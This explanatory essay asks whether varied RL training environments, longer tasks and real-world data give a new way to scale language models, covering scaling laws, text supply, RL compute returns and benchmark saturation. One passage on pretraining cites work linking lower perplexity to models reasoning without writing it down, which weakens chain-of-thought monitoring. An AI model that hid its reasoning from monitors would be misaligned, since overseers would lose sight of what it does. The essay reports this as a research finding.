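# Real-world data, varied environments and long tasks as a further way to scale AI

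## What can be scaled besides compute

Large language models are neural networks trained on text, and since about 2020 the surest way to improve them has been to train them with more compute, meaning more arithmetic. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the compute used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. Since 2024 developers have also used more compute each time a finished model answers a question. Some researchers and companies now argue that a further input matters: the variety of settings in which a model learns to act, the length of the tasks it attempts there, and the data it gathers from the real world. They often call this a new scaling axis, meaning an input that developers can increase separately from the others to improve performance in a regular way.

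### Training, and the two established axes

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model processes a very large body of text and at each point assigns probabilities to the next token, a word or piece of a word. The loss is the penalty for giving a low probability to the token that actually comes next. Training adjusts the model's parameters (also called weights), the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss. Nobody has to label the answers, because the text already contains them. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes roughly 6 × 10²² operations.

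Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows, and it trains the model on attempts at tasks instead of on text. The model tries each task several times, using a given set of actions, and a grader scores each attempt. The grader might be a program that runs tests or another model that marks against a list of criteria. Training then makes the behaviour in the high-scoring attempts more likely. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and the start-ups that supply them, note that common algorithms learn by comparing attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task it always solves or never solves.

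Training compute, the older axis of scaling, covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL). Developers increase it by running more and faster chips for longer, and they use it for bigger models, more text or more RL. At first, RL used only a small share. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours for RL (a GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour), which Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, put at 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. They also cite a more than tenfold rise in RL compute from OpenAI's o1 to its successor, o3.

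Inference compute is the compute a trained model uses while it works, with its weights unchanged. It became a second axis of scaling in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A user can put the compute into one long attempt, which gives the model room to notice and fix mistakes, or into many short ones. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. Extra compute seems to help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. Inference compute can also replace some training compute, but inefficiently. *Inference Scaling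 and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that cutting training compute tenfold requires about 25 times as much compute at inference.

### What a scaling law is

Companies could plan around training compute because its returns turned out to be regular. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a series of training runs, that relates the error of the trained model to the amount of some input. The usual form is a power law with a floor:

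L = K·D^(−α) + L∞

D is the amount of input, such as the number of text tokens or of different settings a model trains in. L is the error that remains. K is a constant that sets the scale and depends on the units. L∞ is the error that no amount of D will remove. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) calls L∞ the irreducible loss and the rest of L the reducible loss. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) explains that for language, L∞ corresponds to the entropy of natural text, because even a perfect model cannot predict with certainty which word a writer will choose next.

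The scaling exponent α is the main quantity of interest. Each doubling of D multiplies the reducible part of the loss by 2^(−α), so with α = 1 a doubling halves it. Real exponents are far smaller. Kaplan and colleagues found about 0.095 for the amount of text (in a formula without a floor), so doubling the text cuts the loss by about 6%, and halving the loss requires about 1,500 times as much text. On a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, the reducible loss falls along a straight line, which forecasters extend to predict the loss at larger D.

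Attempts at a task either succeed or fail, so RL has no smooth loss of this kind. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is 0.69 at 50% success, 0.29 at 75% and zero at 100%. In principle, this measure lets researchers study scaling with varied training settings as they do with text. As RL compute grows, performance tends to follow an S-shaped curve with a ceiling.

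The power laws of Kaplan and colleagues hold for each input only while the other inputs are not the bottleneck, so adding more and more text to a small model brings shrinking gains. The slopes also differ between regimes, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a theorem.

### Environments, tasks and trajectories

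Suppose someone reports that a small calendar program miscounts days in leap years. A model tries to fix the bug in the program's code repository, the folder of files that makes up the project.

The environment is the computer that holds the repository, including the commands the model may run, their effects on the files, and the text they return. The task is the job set within it. It consists of the bug report, the repository in its broken state, and a few unit tests, which are short programs that check whether a piece of code gives the right answer. The tests fail now and should pass after the repair, so they serve as the grader. The trajectory, or rollout, is the record of one attempt, in which the model opens a file, changes a line, runs the tests, finds that one still fails, changes another line and stops.

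The position paper *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, May 2026) formally defines an environment as an executable rule set with six parts: the possible states, the permitted actions, the rule for how an action changes the state, the possible observations, the interface that turns a state into an observation, and the feedback signals, such as test results. It defines a task as a goal with constraints, starting conditions and a way to verify success.

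Other work uses "environment" and "task" more loosely. In classical RL, the scoring rule belongs to the environment and a task is just a starting state. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) still puts the reward inside the environment. The number of environments means little by itself, because Barber and Denain found that a replica of a spreadsheet program may have hundreds of tasks, while a coding "environment" often has exactly one. The 128 software engineering environments in one pool used by He and colleagues came from only 11 repositories. World diversity, the number of distinct underlying repositories, apps or sites, is the safer measure.

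Zhang and colleagues use these terms to separate three ways to give a model more experience. Trajectory scaling collects more or better attempts at much the same tasks, as when the model tries to fix the leap-year bug a thousand times instead of ten. Task scaling adds goals under the same rules, such as fixing five hundred other bugs in the calendar program. Environment scaling changes the rules. The model might have to submit its repair and wait for a verdict instead of running the tests itself, or work through a website instead of typing commands.

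To rule out novelty that exists only in the code, they add a test of behaviour. Let a set Π of probing agents act for H steps in environment E and in environment E′, and record everything they do and see, z. Then compare the two distributions of records by some measure of distance D, and keep the largest distance that any probe finds:

d_beh(E, E′; H, Π) = sup over π in Π of D( P(z₁:H | π, E), P(z₁:H | π, E′) )

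If the result is zero, the agent cannot tell the two environments apart, and they count as one for training purposes. Rewriting the calendar program's test runner to use less memory therefore does not create a new environment, but changing it so that it no longer reports which test failed does create one.

The test is better at ruling out duplicate environments than at measuring the value of new ones. Its result depends on which probes someone chooses and how long they run, and a distance above zero does not show how much a model would learn from the difference. A second repository with the same commands is hard to classify. The agent reads different files there, so the distance is positive, but Zhang et al. also describe environments as having open-ended content and fixed rules, which would make the second repository only new content. He et al. make finer distinctions. They count a new bug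 in the same repository as new content, a different output format from the test runner as new structure, and a different repository as a new world. The distinction matters because new worlds had the steepest returns in their training experiments.

Zhang and colleagues classify a pipeline that produces several things at once by its main product. If a generator makes websites but checks only the buttons and paths that its own tasks require, they count it as task scaling, because nobody can reuse the sites freely under new rules. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "environment scaling" more broadly, to include harder tasks, more realistic observations and more frequent feedback. The position paper acknowledges that a product with a stable interface may get most of its benefit from more tasks in one environment rather than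 from more environments.

### Four things under one name

Talk of a new axis runs together at least four inputs, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest.

The AI company Apodex (2026) calls executable environments a "scaling surface" alongside parameters, data and inference compute, by which it means training models in more varied environments. In the running example, the model would train on a thousand repositories instead of ten.

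Training tasks can also be made longer within the same environment. The model might have to rewrite the whole calendar program for another operating system, still in the same repository. Barber and Denain heard growing interest in such work from the people they interviewed. The number of steps an agent takes is a poor measure of a task's length. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can stretch a twenty-operation task to eighty, so a step count partly measures the agent's inefficiency. The hours a skilled person would need depend only on the task. The evaluation group METR uses these hours to define a model's time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, distinguishes the length of a task from the time horizon of a model.

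A finished model can also interact with its environment for longer. With the same bug and the same weights, it may take two hundred steps over the repair instead of twenty. *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) presents the number of interaction steps as a new axis of scaling at the time of use. The user has to pay for the extra steps again on each job, whereas a developer can spread the cost of training over every later use.

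Finally, more data can come from real use, such as records of which repairs programmers asked for and which they kept. The maker of the code editor Cursor can build training tasks from its users' data, so real use may also supply varied environments or long tasks. Most RL still takes place in simulated settings because, according to Li and colleagues, real interaction is costly, can be dangerous, raises privacy problems and cannot be reproduced. The last is a serious problem for RL, which needs several attempts from the same starting state, because a live business cannot be reset between attempts.

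### What would make an input an axis

An input should count as a separate scaling axis only if developers can increase it while compute stays fixed, its returns are regular enough to extrapolate, and it is not merely a way of using compute. An input that fails any of these tests can still matter a great deal.

A developer can increase the amount of pretraining text at fixed compute by halving the size of the model and training it on twice as much text. The number of environments can also be increased at fixed compute. He et al. raised it 32-fold while every run kept the same 256,000 pairings of task and environment, eight attempts at each, and 1,000 updates of the weights, so each environment was used less often. Building the extra environments still adds to the cost. Increasing the number of attempts per task does take more compute, since 32 times as many attempts used 32 times as many tokens.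 Training tasks can be made longer at fixed compute, but generally only if the model makes fewer attempts, because AISI found that the longer a person would need for a task, the more tokens even the most economical successful attempt uses.

To show that scaling is regular, a curve must predict later results, not just fit past ones closely. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of an RL run, let the run continue to 100,000, and found that the later results followed the curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that two standard formulas for RL compute fitted the observed range almost perfectly. Their predictions held up well to twice the compute in mathematics but were less dependable in coding and planning, where training is noisier. Most of the environments considered here resemble coding and planning more than mathematics. Diminishing returns, which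 Huang and colleagues warn of when developers merely add more environments, do not rule out regular scaling, because every power law has them.

To test whether an input does more than use up compute, we have to compare it with other uses of the same amount of compute. Shen and colleagues did this with a small model that carries out tasks on websites. When they prompted it to check again after it reported a task finished, its success rate rose from about 23% to at least 28%. Using a similar number of tokens to think longer before each step, or to vote among several candidate actions, gained less than 3%. They argue that another step in the environment provides new information, while longer thinking only reworks the information the model already has. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The test had 62 tasks, so five percentage points is about three tasks, and too many rechecks made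 the results worse.

Longer tasks complicate the comparison, because a bigger job takes more work from anyone. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Greenblatt (2026) proposes measuring a model's cost as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same job. If a new model finishes an eight-hour job for eight times the price of a one-hour job, the fraction is unchanged, and the improvement came from something other than extra inference compute. If the fraction rises, the model is succeeding by using more compute for the same amount of work. The philosopher Toby Ord replied that the measured cost curves of several OpenAI models cross, with a newer model cheaper at some task lengths and more expensive at others. Greenblatt answered that those curves, drawn from METR's data, show how agents perform when they are cut off early, and that an agent set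 up to work within a small budget would probably do better.

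## The argument that static data and fixed benchmarks are running out

The case for varied environments usually begins with the claim that the older inputs are wearing out. No single author makes the whole argument, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Developers will soon have used up the human-written text that is worth training on.
2. A system that learns by imitating people cannot get far beyond what people already know.
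3. More RL compute improves models only slowly, so it cannot take over from pretraining.
4. The leading models score near the top of fixed benchmarks, so developers can no longer steer by them.
5. Further progress therefore depends on data that AI systems produce by acting in many varied environments.

Even if the first four statements are all true, they only show that the alternatives are weak. The conclusion also needs a reason to expect varied environments to do better. That reason comes mostly from an analogy with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

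### The supply of human text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that the stock of public human-written text is around 300 trillion tokens, excluding poor-quality text and allowing for models to train on the same text several times. Epoch AI, which published the study, gave a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. If the trends of 2024 continued, language models would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, or sooner if developers heavily overtrained their models. Overtraining means training a small model on more text than is efficient so that it costs less to run.

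That forecast dates from June 2024, and the period it covers has now begun. Rough arithmetic suggests that the largest training runs could be close to the limit. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) used about 6 × 10²⁶ operations as a leading pretraining budget in mid-2025. If that budget grew fivefold in a year, the trend Epoch AI estimates, it would reach 3 × 10²⁷ by mid-2026. At six operations per parameter per token, this is enough to train a model with 5 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens, or a model with 1 trillion parameters on 500 trillion. Whether text is already in short supply therefore depends on the size of the models, which the leading companies rarely disclose, and on which end of Epoch AI's interval is right.

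The pretraining loss of OpenAI's new models is falling faster, whereas a shortage that held pretraining back should make it fall more slowly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published the loss of its models back to GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT. The loss is given as log-perplexity, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the right token, averaged over the text (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The probability that a model typically gave to the right token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

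*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to these data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast.

The break may reflect OpenAI's own history more than pretraining in general. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once, in a model from about March 2026. If so, the steep stretch should flatten soon, once that backlog is used up. Since GPT-3.5, the fall has averaged only about 0.06 a year.

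The measurement also has weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Toby Ord suspects the result is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI has only a small amount of held-out text. OpenAI may also not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so a tokenizer that produces them would make the newer models look worse than they were and the flat years look flatter. The held-out text is also code from OpenAI's codebase, and a developer can improve a model's predictions of code just by adding more code to the training mix.

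OpenAI's loss has departed from its old trend, but two broader, composite indices of capability have not. According to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish site Techkoll, METR's researchers suspect that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. This could explain the discrepancy, though METR offers it only as a hypothesis.

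Even so, pretraining still improves models. Anthropic's loss has also been falling, as its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, showed in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that models reason better without writing anything down when their base model, the model after pretraining, has a lower perplexity. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and this unwritten reasoning. A model that can do more of its reasoning without writing it down should need fewer tokens for the same problem, so better pretraining may replace some of the inference compute that reasoning models use. Pachocki goes further and holds that most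 other methods in AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data.

None of this enlarges the stock of human text, and Villalobos and colleagues may well be right about that stock. A plot of loss against time cannot show whether gains came from more text, better-chosen text, model-written text or better algorithms, and Raschka would rather see loss plotted against training compute. Still, pretraining has kept improving despite the limited stock, though people who appeal to the shortage often assume otherwise.

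### Imitation and experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the RL researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that other data would be useful even if text were unlimited, because some knowledge, such as theorems nobody has proved, is not yet in any human text and cannot be learned by imitation. They also expect any fixed method of generating synthetic data to fall behind a model that keeps improving. Data from an agent's own interaction with an environment avoids this problem, because a stronger agent reaches situations that a weaker one never did.

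Their main example is AlphaProof, a system that proves theorems in a formal language. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more through RL, with a proof-checking program as the environment. AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton want to extend this kind of learning to the rest of the world, with agents that learn from a stream of experience lasting months or years. Today's language models mostly have short conversations and carry little or nothing from one to the next. A health assistant, for instance, could follow a user's sleep and activity through a wearable device and adapt its advice as trends emerge. The agent's actions and observations would also be grounded, meaning it would work through software, sensors or a robotic arm as well as exchange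 text with a person.

The agent's rewards would also be grounded, meaning they would come from the consequences of its actions. For example, a user who eats a cake and reports whether it was tasty supplies a grounded reward, while an expert who rates the cake after only reading the recipe is prejudging it. Prejudgement limits what the agent can learn, because the agent gets no credit for a good recipe that the expert expected to fail.

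An agent that pursued one measured quantity, such as profit or heart rate, would be hard to direct. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a reward with two levels. A neural network selects and combines measured signals to suit the user's goal, so that "improve my fitness" might become a function of heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's satisfaction is then used to correct the network when it picks the wrong signals.

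Silver and Sutton's best evidence, however, comes from areas where feedback is fast, exact and easy to obtain. A proof checker immediately shows whether a proof is valid, and the rules of chess immediately determine the result of a finished game. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier RL systems never moved from simulators to open-ended problems, and they expect agents with access to the real world to do so. But the carbon dioxide level, which they suggest as a reward for a climate-science agent, takes years to respond to the agent's actions and has many other causes.

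AlphaProof is also weak evidence for the value of varied environments. It went from a hundred thousand proofs to a hundred million in a single environment, which Zhang and colleagues would class as more trajectories and tasks under the same rules. The essay's points about streams and grounded rewards mainly support longer tasks and real-world data, so someone could accept all of it and still think that ten environments are as good as a thousand.

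Language models have now produced new mathematics, so a system that begins with human text can go beyond it. This does not show that imitation alone can surpass its source, because those models were trained with RL as well as pretraining.

### How much RL compute buys

Ord (2025), in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, argues that developers would get little for their money if they spent more on the RL they already do. He bases this on charts that OpenAI published with its reasoning models.

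The launch of o1 in September 2024 came with two graphs of its accuracy on AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students. One plots accuracy against RL compute and the other against inference compute, both on logarithmic axes. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, about half the slope. At half the slope, going from 20% to 80% takes twice as many factors of ten, so it would take about 10,000 times the RL compute. A later chart for o3 is roughly consistent with this, with a rise from about 26% to 88% over four factors of ten. The 10,000 is rounded up, since straight-line arithmetic gives about 4,300 from the o1 chart and 7,400 from the o3 chart.

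Ord then compares RL with pretraining, where each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times the compute of the one before. Two earlier studies estimated that matching such an increase takes about 1,000 times the inference compute, which is close to the 625 times implied by MIRI's figure of 25 times for each factor of ten. Doubling the number of factors of ten once more, from three to six, gives a millionfold increase in RL compute.

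| Improvement | Pretraining compute | Inference compute | RL compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 20% to 80% on AIME | no estimate | 100× | 10,000× |
| One GPT generation | 100× | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |

At first, scaling up RL added little to total training compute only because RL began so small. In Ord's illustration, o1's RL adds 1% to the compute of pretraining and o3's adds 10%, so a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by less than a tenth. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, as an xAI chart suggested for Grok 4 in July 2025, the next tenfold increase takes the total from two units to eleven, or 5.5 times as much. Ord expected another jump or two beyond GPT-5, after which RL would no longer bring gains for little extra compute. Most improvement would then have to come from longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of every use.

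The second row of the table is much less reliable than the first. It multiplies a rule of thumb about inference by a slope from one mathematics competition, and any error in either grows with each factor of ten. Converting to inference compute also leaves out part of what RL does. Accuracy levels off as a model thinks for longer, and RL can raise that level. When it does, the older model can't catch up however long it thinks, so no amount of inference compute is equivalent to the RL.

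Ord connects the slow scaling with the small amount of information that RL gets from each unit of compute. But a constant inefficiency would only shift the curve along a logarithmic axis, leaving it just as steep. The curve flattens only if the inefficiency grows during training, which could happen if attempts get longer. During the training of DeepSeek's R1, the model's answers grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps. That alone would halve the slope, though developers could recover some of the lost steepness by limiting the length of answers.

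Ord's charts show compute but not the supply of tasks, which is their main gap as evidence about varied environments. Companies started with so little RL compute that they could increase it more easily than they could build new tasks, so part of the poor return may come from training too often on the same tasks. If so, his numbers are a reason to build more environments, but they could equally be a reason for caution, because training in new environments also uses RL compute.

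A different reading of the same period makes RL look powerful. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), published in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o. It concludes that 18 months of gains came only from RL compute and other post-training (training after pretraining). OpenAI's loss figures, published ten months later, broadly fit this account. Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly moved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

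The word "alone" is too strong, since reasoning models also use far more inference compute. OpenAI was also buying hundreds of replica websites for training, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from more RL compute and how much from more varied tasks. Kourabi and Patel say that other labs, namely Anthropic, xAI and especially Google, gained significantly from larger pretraining runs, and that Google probably spent less than 5% as much compute on post-training as on pretraining for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

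Composite measures suggest that RL brought more than a single jump. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that an index built from many benchmarks began rising faster at roughly the time when reasoning models appeared and the leading companies turned to RL. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2026) breaks the index down by company and finds that the rate of progress roughly doubled at OpenAI in the second half of 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic started large-scale RL later. Both companies kept progressing at the faster rate afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that RL adds little. This does not refute Ord's forecast, because better pretraining may have made up for weaker returns to RL during 2026.

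### Worn-out tests and stalled capabilities

Scores on a fixed benchmark flatten near the top even when models keep improving. Suppose a new model triples the odds of success on every task. If the old model solved 50% of the tasks, the new one solves 75%, but if the old model solved 97%, the new one solves only 99%, a difference that a few faulty graders could hide. Scores also rise without any gain in ability if some of the tasks have leaked into the training data.

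In February 2026 OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified, which uses real bug reports from open-source Python projects, had lost its value as a benchmark, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Models still have room to improve on harder, newer benchmarks. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition released in October 2026, grades a code change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it. A month later, the best score in Anthropic's comparison was 49.1%.

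Other tests use comparisons instead of an answer key. In OpenAI's GDPval, experts choose between a model's work and a professional's on more than a thousand tasks from 44 occupations. Kourabi and Patel report that experts rated the work of GPT-5.2, the best model in January 2026, at least as highly as the professional's about 71% of the time. If a model beat the professional every time, the test could no longer measure any further improvement.

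Researchers can tell whether a benchmark is saturated or models have stopped improving by checking whether the same models still differ on harder or newer tests. A composite index such as Epoch AI's makes this check routine, and on that index progress sped up while individual benchmarks were saturating. The index is too imprecise to rank models with similar scores. At the end of 2025, it put Gemini 3 Pro at 154 and GPT-5.2 at 152, with uncertainty intervals seven or eight points wide.

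In his 2025 essay *The Second Half*, Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued that the field now has a recipe (pretraining on language, scale, and reasoning before acting) that beats new benchmarks without much new invention, so choosing what to measure matters more than finding another training method. He criticized most benchmarks for running without a human in the loop, since real work involves people who answer questions and change their minds. He also objected that most treat tasks as independent, even though an engineer who has fixed ten bugs in a repository is quicker with the eleventh.

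Benchmark saturation alone is a reason to write new tests, but not to train models differently. It is relevant to training because an environment with a grader can be used for both testing and training. A company that builds a realistic office environment to test its models can also train them in it, although the environment then stops being a fair test.

### The analogy with GPT-3

Barnett and colleagues compare today's RL with language models before 2020, when researchers pretrained a model on text and then adjusted it separately for each task, such as translation or answering questions. GPT-3, which was much larger and trained on a wider range of text, could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and it often beat the specialised models. Barnett and colleagues argue that, similarly, RL on a few environments produces skills that fail outside the training settings, but RL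 on thousands of varied environments would produce a model that adapts quickly to unfamiliar tasks. They run Mechanize, a start-up that builds RL environments, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion.

They estimate how much work this would take by scaling up DeepSeek-R1:

- R1 trained on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each for a person, that is 50,000 hours, or about six years without a break.
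- Its RL stage used about 6 × 10²³ operations.
- RL on the scale of a leading pretraining run would use about 6 × 10²⁶, a thousand times as much.
- If each task gets the same number of attempts and repeats as before, the tasks must also grow a thousandfold, to about 6,000 years of human work.

Barnett and colleagues round this up to 10,000 years and claim only that the order of magnitude is right. Even that depends heavily on the number of attempts, since a developer who makes ten times as many attempts at each task needs a tenth of the tasks. These are years of work without a break, so 10,000 of them equal more than 40,000 working years of 2,000 hours. They compare their figure with the effort behind the game GTA V or Windows Server 2008, each about 10,000 years by the estimates they cite. If those are ordinary working years, training would require as much effort as several projects of that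 size.

More importantly, the calculation shows how many tasks it takes to occupy a given amount of compute, but not how many a model needs before it generalises or how different they have to be. A developer could reach the 10,000-year figure using only variations on mathematics problems.

Nobody could write that many tasks by hand, so Barnett and colleagues propose getting them from existing software through what they call replication training. The model receives a detailed specification of a program and writes its own version, and a grader runs it alongside the original to check that the two behave identically. Training would start with simple command-line encryption tools and move on to websites, professional software and games. Replicating a program of perhaps 10,000 lines would require the model to follow instructions exactly, notice its earlier mistakes, and maintain the quality of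 its work through a task that would take a person months.

Replication training is attractive because the internet is full of software to copy, as it was full of text for pretraining, and because success is fairly objective. Barnett and colleagues concede that good tests remain hard to write and that programmers seldom have to copy a program exactly. They also doubt that the method would teach management or planning outside software. By Zhang and colleagues' standard, much of it would count as task scaling, because the model writes code under the same rules whether it is copying an encryption tool or a game. It is therefore a better source of long tasks than of varied environments.

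### Whether breadth leads to generalisation

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, sees the demand for environments as a symptom of models generalising far worse than people. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every technique, but has a worse career than a more talented student who does well after 100 hours. He also suspected that companies take ideas for training environments from the benchmarks they want to do well on, which would help explain why models score highly on tests but still make elementary mistakes in use.

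Patel, who is not part of SemiAnalysis, turned this into a dilemma in an essay the following month. Companies pay for environments that teach a model to use a web browser or a spreadsheet. If models will soon learn on the job as people do, he argued, that effort is largely wasted, because they could learn to use the spreadsheet at work. If they won't, human-level AI is further away than the companies claim, because most jobs involve many small skills specific to one workplace, and nobody will build environments for those.

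Barnett and colleagues are betting on a third possibility that the dilemma leaves out, which is that training in enough different settings may itself produce the ability to learn on the job. GPT-3 became able to learn from examples in its prompt by predicting a great variety of documents, though nobody trained it specifically to do so. Sutskever's talented student also had years of varied experience before the first programming exercise. The GPT-3 precedent is only suggestive, because its training text covered almost every subject people write about, while a collection of environments contains only what somebody chose to build, and most of the demand so far is for coding.

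Tests in held-out environments can help settle the question. If breadth produces generalisation, a model should do better in applications it has never seen as developers add unrelated applications to its training, even if the base model and the total amount of RL stay the same. If Patel is right, each new environment should mostly improve performance in that environment and closely related ones. If most of a model's ability comes from pretraining, as Pachocki believes, improving the base model should help more in unfamiliar applications than adding environments.

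## Why longer tasks should be harder to learn from

Replication training would give models programming jobs that take a person months. A model can learn from such a job only if some of its attempts succeed and others fail. Simple arithmetic suggests that nearly all attempts at very long tasks will fail.

### How length affects success and learning

Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each step right with probability q, and the attempt succeeds only if every step is right. Assume also that errors are independent, so that a mistake at one step does not make the next more likely, and that the model cannot repair a mistake. The chance of getting the first two steps right is then q × q, the chance of getting the first three right is q × q × q, and so on up to the whole task:

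P = qⁿ

A model that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 500-step task 0.7% of the time.

Suppose the RL algorithm compares attempts at the task in groups of eight. All the attempts in a group succeed with probability P⁸ and all fail with probability (1 − P)⁸, so the chance of a mixed result is

1 − P⁸ − (1 − P)⁸

| Steps in the task | Success per step | Success on the whole task | Groups of eight with mixed results |
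|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 37% | 97% |
| 500 | 99% | 0.7% | 5% |
| 500 | 99.9% | 61% | 98% |

Lengthening the task fivefold makes almost every group useless, but cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% makes almost every group useful again.

Even when a group of attempts includes both successes and failures, the model learns less from it if the task is long. If the model gets each step right 99% of the time, a failed 500-step attempt contains about five wrong steps and 495 right ones, and training on a single pass-or-fail score makes all 500 less likely. The right steps also appear in successful attempts, so the penalties on them eventually cancel out, but this takes more attempts the longer the task is.

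Each attempt also takes roughly five times as many tokens, because it has five times as many steps. Only about a nineteenth as many groups are mixed, so each useful group takes about 95 times as many tokens.

Longer attempts also need more computation for attention, the operation by which a language model relates each token to the ones before it. In standard attention, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length, so an attempt five times as long needs 25 times as many. The rest of the computation grows only in proportion to length, so this matters mainly in very long attempts, and some newer designs replace part of the attention with less demanding operations. The time an attempt takes is harder to reduce. More chips can run more attempts at once, but the steps within one attempt have to happen in order, and the model gets no score until the last one is done.

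### The information in a pass-or-fail score

Ord describes the same problem in terms of information in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, a model can learn something from every token. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a partly trained model can already guess much of the text, so Ord estimates that a token adds about 3 bits for most of the run. (The losses that OpenAI published for its own code imply only 1.1 to 1.4 bits, but code is unusually predictable.)

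In RL, a pass-or-fail score gives a model at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. Ord assumes a typical attempt by an early reasoning model is 10,000 tokens long, which works out to at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per token. He guesses that software tasks that take a person an hour and a half need a million tokens, which lowers the maximum to a millionth of a bit per token. He estimates that a model gets between a thousand and a million times less information from an hour of RL than from an hour of pretraining.

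A score carries a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. In general it carries

−P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

bits, which approaches zero as P approaches 0 or 1. An essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast therefore splits the information per unit of compute into two factors, the number of attempts per unit of compute and the number of bits per attempt, and argues that the second is also very low for most of an RL run. Both factors fall in the worked example. Going from 100 steps to 500 leaves a fifth as many attempts for the same number of tokens, and each score carries 0.06 bits instead of 0.95, so the information per token falls about 80-fold.

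These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord acknowledges that actual learning may be well below them in either kind of training. Bits also differ in value, since knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful, while much of the information in web text is the exact wording of hastily written comments.

Ord's best guess is that RL improved models so much by deepening their skill at particular tasks while sacrificing breadth. DeepMind's early RL agents became superhuman at single Atari games, but training on one game usually impeded learning another. If language models are similar, RL on long tasks will mostly improve performance on those tasks. Training on long tasks would also leave room for less variety, because a fixed amount of compute covers fewer long attempts, which a developer can spread over fewer environments.

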